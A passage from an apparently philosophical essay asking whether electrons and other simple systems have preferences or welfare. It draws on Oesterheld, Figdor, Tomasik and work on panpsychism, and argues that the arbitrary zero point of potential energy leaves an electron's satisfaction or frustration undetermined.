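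P(u | s) = P(s | u) P(u) / P(s).

Here P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked s. P(u) is the plausibility of that goal in advance, which is higher for simpler goals. It is low for goals tailored to the structure, such as the trivial goal of doing exactly what the structure does, which fits every deterministic system.

For example, suppose that any of 1,000 structures could occupy a patch of the grid. Two of them keep a nearby cell flashing, and 900, including those two, let disorder increase. A chooser who wanted flashing would pick each of the two with probability 1/2. One who wanted disorder would pick each of the 900 with probability 1/900, and one who didn't care would pick each of the 1,000 with probability 1/1,000. Suppose we initially assign a probability of 1% to each of the first two goals and 98% to indifference. If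 we then find one of the two flashing structures in the patch, the probability that its goal is flashing rises to 83%. If we find one of the other 898 that let disorder increase, the probability that its goal is disorder rises only to 1.1%. This fits Oesterheld's remark that we don't usually say a thing prefers entropy just because entropy increases around it, since entropy increases almost everywhere.

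Oesterheld defines a structure's welfare as the average utility u(h) of the world's whole history h over all possible utility functions u, weighted by these probabilities. The total includes every structure that ever exists. Oesterheld relies on meaningless structures being almost certainly indifferent, so that they have little effect on the total. But in the example, if all utilities are on the same scale, 75 of the ordinary structures would together give disorder about as much weight as one flashing structure gives to flashing. Oesterheld recognises that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check because no computer could carry out the full calculation, even in principle.

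Oesterheld also says that the "true intentions" these probabilities seem to describe don't exist, because only the structure does. To give the formula a meaning, he equates a structure's goal with the goal of an imaginary entity that chose the structure. A real person did choose the thermostat's structure. For an electron, the formula gives only what someone might have wanted if they had put it there, which is different from the electron wanting anything.

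### Neurons that prefer vertical lines

Scientists already say that some very simple things have preferences. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?*, gives examples that the philosopher Carrie Figdor collected from influential neuroscience works. In one, from 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described a cell as "preferring" a slit of light with a particular width and orientation. Figdor holds that such sentences are literal. According to a review of her book *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks that a psychological verb refers to the same kind of thing whether a scientist applies it to a child or to a neuron. Schwitzgebel compares this use to the verb "crawl", which arguably applies literally to worms even though they have no legs.

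Figdor's view doesn't extend to electrons as it stands. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she says her view is about what scientists mean, so a sentence about a neuron's preferences could be literal and still false. She also limits her view to biology for now, for empirical reasons that could change. She agrees with Schwitzgebel that she is not a radical panpsychist.

One of Schwitzgebel's readers replied that neuroscientists use "preference" as a technical term for tuning, and would show a doubter a graph of how often the cell fires in response to each stimulus. Another said that a weighted die could be said to prefer rolling a six, but that this is shorthand for physical effects. A third wondered why anyone would stop at neurons, when chemists say that atoms prefer eight electrons in their outer shell. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), a commentary on Figdor's book, argues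 that most of these uses merely extend older and possibly behaviourist senses of the words. Figdor replies that critics who distinguish a human sense from a technical one cannot draw the line without assuming what they are trying to prove.

Figdor may be right that cells literally "prefer" things, but this might not matter much morally. Suppose a cell fires 50 times a second when the animal sees a vertical line and 5 times a second when it sees a horizontal one. Even if the cell literally prefers vertical lines, an experimenter who shows the animal horizontal lines all afternoon has not obviously harmed the cell. If "prefer" applies to as many things as Figdor thinks, we can conclude less about something from the fact that it has preferences. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she expects that people will eventually have to give up the idea that humans have a special moral status.

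### Feelings, desires, judgements and choices

What matters to someone may be how she feels, what she craves, what she judges to be better or what she chooses, and these can conflict. A smoker who is trying to quit may crave a cigarette, judge that she is better off without it, turn it down and feel miserable. Whether she got what she wanted depends on which of the four we use to judge.

The repulsion between electrons resembles only choice, and not closely, because an electron doesn't compare options. And choice alone may not be enough for welfare. It is hard to see how losing would be bad for a being that plays chess to win but feels nothing, wants nothing and doesn't think that winning matters. In another essay on Reducing Suffering, about the simple processes inside larger systems, Tomasik agrees that a system more legitimately has a preference if it evaluates alternatives than if it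 gives a fixed response. However, he sees traces of such evaluation in simple physical systems too.

Panpsychists have another reason for crediting electrons with feelings, which doesn't depend on how electrons behave. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, consider a version on which physics describes only what mass and charge do, and what they are in themselves is experience. Particles' experiences then have to explain human experience, including pain. They find it hard to see how particles' experiences could explain pain without being pleasant or unpleasant in some way. Roelofs and Kuske (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, answer that pleasantness might arise from an arrangement of elements that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If so, panpsychism gives electrons moral standing only if every kind of consciousness matters, including kinds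 that feel neither good nor bad. According to Tomasik, the thesis *If matter matters* concludes that electrons don't warrant moral consideration even if panpsychism is true.

Physics also gives a reason to doubt that anything could be better or worse for an electron. All electrons have the same mass and charge, and swapping two of them leaves the world unchanged. An electron's position and speed change, but these describe its relation to other things. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that if electrons had thoughts, they would have inner states that could vary, and collisions would then produce a different number of particles, which physicists would have noticed. Similar reasoning helped show that each type of quark comes in three varieties, because some collisions produce about three times as many quarks as they would if each type came in only one.

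A panpsychist can reply that experience isn't among the properties physicists detect, but that doesn't explain how an electron's experience could vary. Gottlieb and Fischer cite an argument that electrons have experiences continuously, just as they have mass. Since electrons last as long as the universe, they conclude that if electrons have any welfare, each may be capable of far more of it than a human being. However, if an electron's experience is as constant as its mass, nothing we do can improve it.

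We can still destroy electrons. When an electron meets its antiparticle, the positron, in an accelerator, both can disappear and leave two photons. Destroying an electron might spare it a bad future or deprive it of a good one, and Gottlieb and Fischer point out that we have no idea which.

### Satisfied or merely less frustrated

The same uncertainty affects everything an electron does. Tomasik says that when two electrons move apart, they crudely notice and avoid something, as an animal avoids what hurts it. Roelofs and Kuske object that the movement fits the pain of being close and the pleasure of being far apart equally well. When the forces on a particle balance, it might be completely content or intensely frustrated. They suggest that this symmetry may even be evidence that electrons feel neither pleasure nor pain. Gottlieb and Fischer compare electrons with eels. If eels kept away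 from each other, we could infer that they disliked being close, because we know something about their evolution and physiology. A bacterium at least maintains itself, so an observer has some basis for calling a change good or bad for it. Tomasik recognises the difficulty too, and suggests that any net force, attractive or repulsive, might be a sign of dissatisfaction.

I think the physics of potentials extends this argument. The force on a ball depends only on the slope of its potential energy, F = −dV/dx, so adding a constant to V doesn't change how the ball moves. Suppose that low energy satisfies a ball, so that −V measures its welfare, and that a half-kilogram ball rolls into a hollow one metre deep. If a physicist measures height from the bottom, the ball's welfare is −4.9 joules at the rim and 0 at the bottom, so it merely stops being frustrated when it comes to rest. If she measures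 from the rim, its welfare is 0 at the rim and 4.9 at the bottom, so it is never frustrated and ends up satisfied. Both descriptions predict the same motion.

Some zero points may seem more natural than others. Physicists usually say that two charges have no potential energy when they are infinitely far apart, because this simplifies their equations. By that convention, two electrons a nanometre apart have an energy of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and an electron and a proton at the same distance have −2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. One could call the first pair frustrated and the second content, but the convention is no evidence that an electron on its own would feel neutral. Relativity offers a less arbitrary zero, because all energy has gravitational effects. Measured from there, an electron at rest has 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about 350,000 times as much as the pair of electrons gains by being close, so every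 electron would be deeply frustrated, whatever its surroundings.

One can also redescribe repulsion as attraction. Suppose a negatively charged bead slides along a wire between two negatively charged posts. It settles in the middle and returns there after a small push, as it would if a suitable spring tied it to the midpoint. An observer can see whether the apparatus has posts or a spring, but the bead's motion doesn't show whether the bead is fleeing the ends or seeking the middle.

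The choice of zero doesn't affect comparisons between two states of the same ball, since the bottom is 4.9 joules better than the rim either way, but it matters when the number of balls can change. Adding balls can never improve the world if each ball's welfare runs from −4.9 to 0, and can never make it worse if the range is 0 to 4.9. Oesterheld suggests that limiting utilities to a range such as 0 to 1 would avoid problems with infinities. An extra structure could then never directly lower the total, whereas with a range from −1 to 0 it could never directly raise it. Tomasik wonders whether a future civilisation should reduce the amount of physics in the universe, but physics can't determine whether doing so would be a kindness.

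People's choices alone don't reveal a zero point either, but people provide other evidence. Tomasik notes that one can often raise or lower all of a learning program's rewards by the same amount without changing its behaviour, so the sign of a reward can't distinguish pleasure from pain. A program choosing between buttons worth 5 and 2 will press the first, and will still do so if the rewards fall to −1 and −4. If it can also stop playing for a reward that stays at 0, it will keep playing with the first pair of rewards and stop with the second. Tomasik proposes a similar test for anyone able to think about her own experience, which is whether she would rather be unconscious for a while. The program's stopping wouldn't show that it had been suffering, but it would show that it ranked playing below not playing, whereas an electron has no option to stop.

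In that essay Tomasik calls preferences "high-level, fictional attributions", which fit a system better or worse depending on how much else it does. For example, a waist-high boulder on a beach is about as much a table as a chair. Adding a wooden back would make it more of a chair, and adding a tablecloth and salt shakers would make it more of a table. An electron has few features that could favour one reading over another. The comparison suits electrons, though someone with toothache may doubt that her pain is a matter of how well a concept fits her.

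Tomasik proposes to value a system by averaging over its possible readings, each weighted by its plausibility. If an electron is equally likely to be content, worth +1, or frustrated, worth −1, the average is zero, and so is the total for 10⁸⁰ electrons. If frustration counts double, as it might for someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness, the average is −0.5, and the total is again overwhelming. Only the evaluator's priorities differ between the two calculations.

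Concern for electrons may therefore be a case of projection. Tomasik imagines molecules as little creatures going about their day, then warns that this isn't legitimate, because it gives them mental machinery that exists only in our imagination. Roelofs and Kuske quote the philosopher Simon James, who asks whether a chipped vase has been damaged or has merely changed from one state to another, and answers that calling it damage reflects human views. Tomasik can partly avoid the charge of projection by calling panpsychism a moral attitude, since he is then openly expressing his own concern, like the respondent in 2009 who said that a planet should not hit Earth. But then the 10⁸⁰ atoms give a reason to act only to people who already share that attitude.

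We would make the opposite error if we concluded that electrons feel nothing merely because they are tiny and strange. Gottlieb and Fischer accept that electrons may matter if panpsychism is true, but think this gives us no reason to behave differently, because we can't predict whether anything we do is good or bad for them. They compare electrons to conscious aliens too far away for us ever to affect. They also think we have a vanishingly small chance of finding out what is good for electrons, since we have no idea how to begin. This is their reply to the objection that, with so many electrons, we should spend enormous sums on trying.
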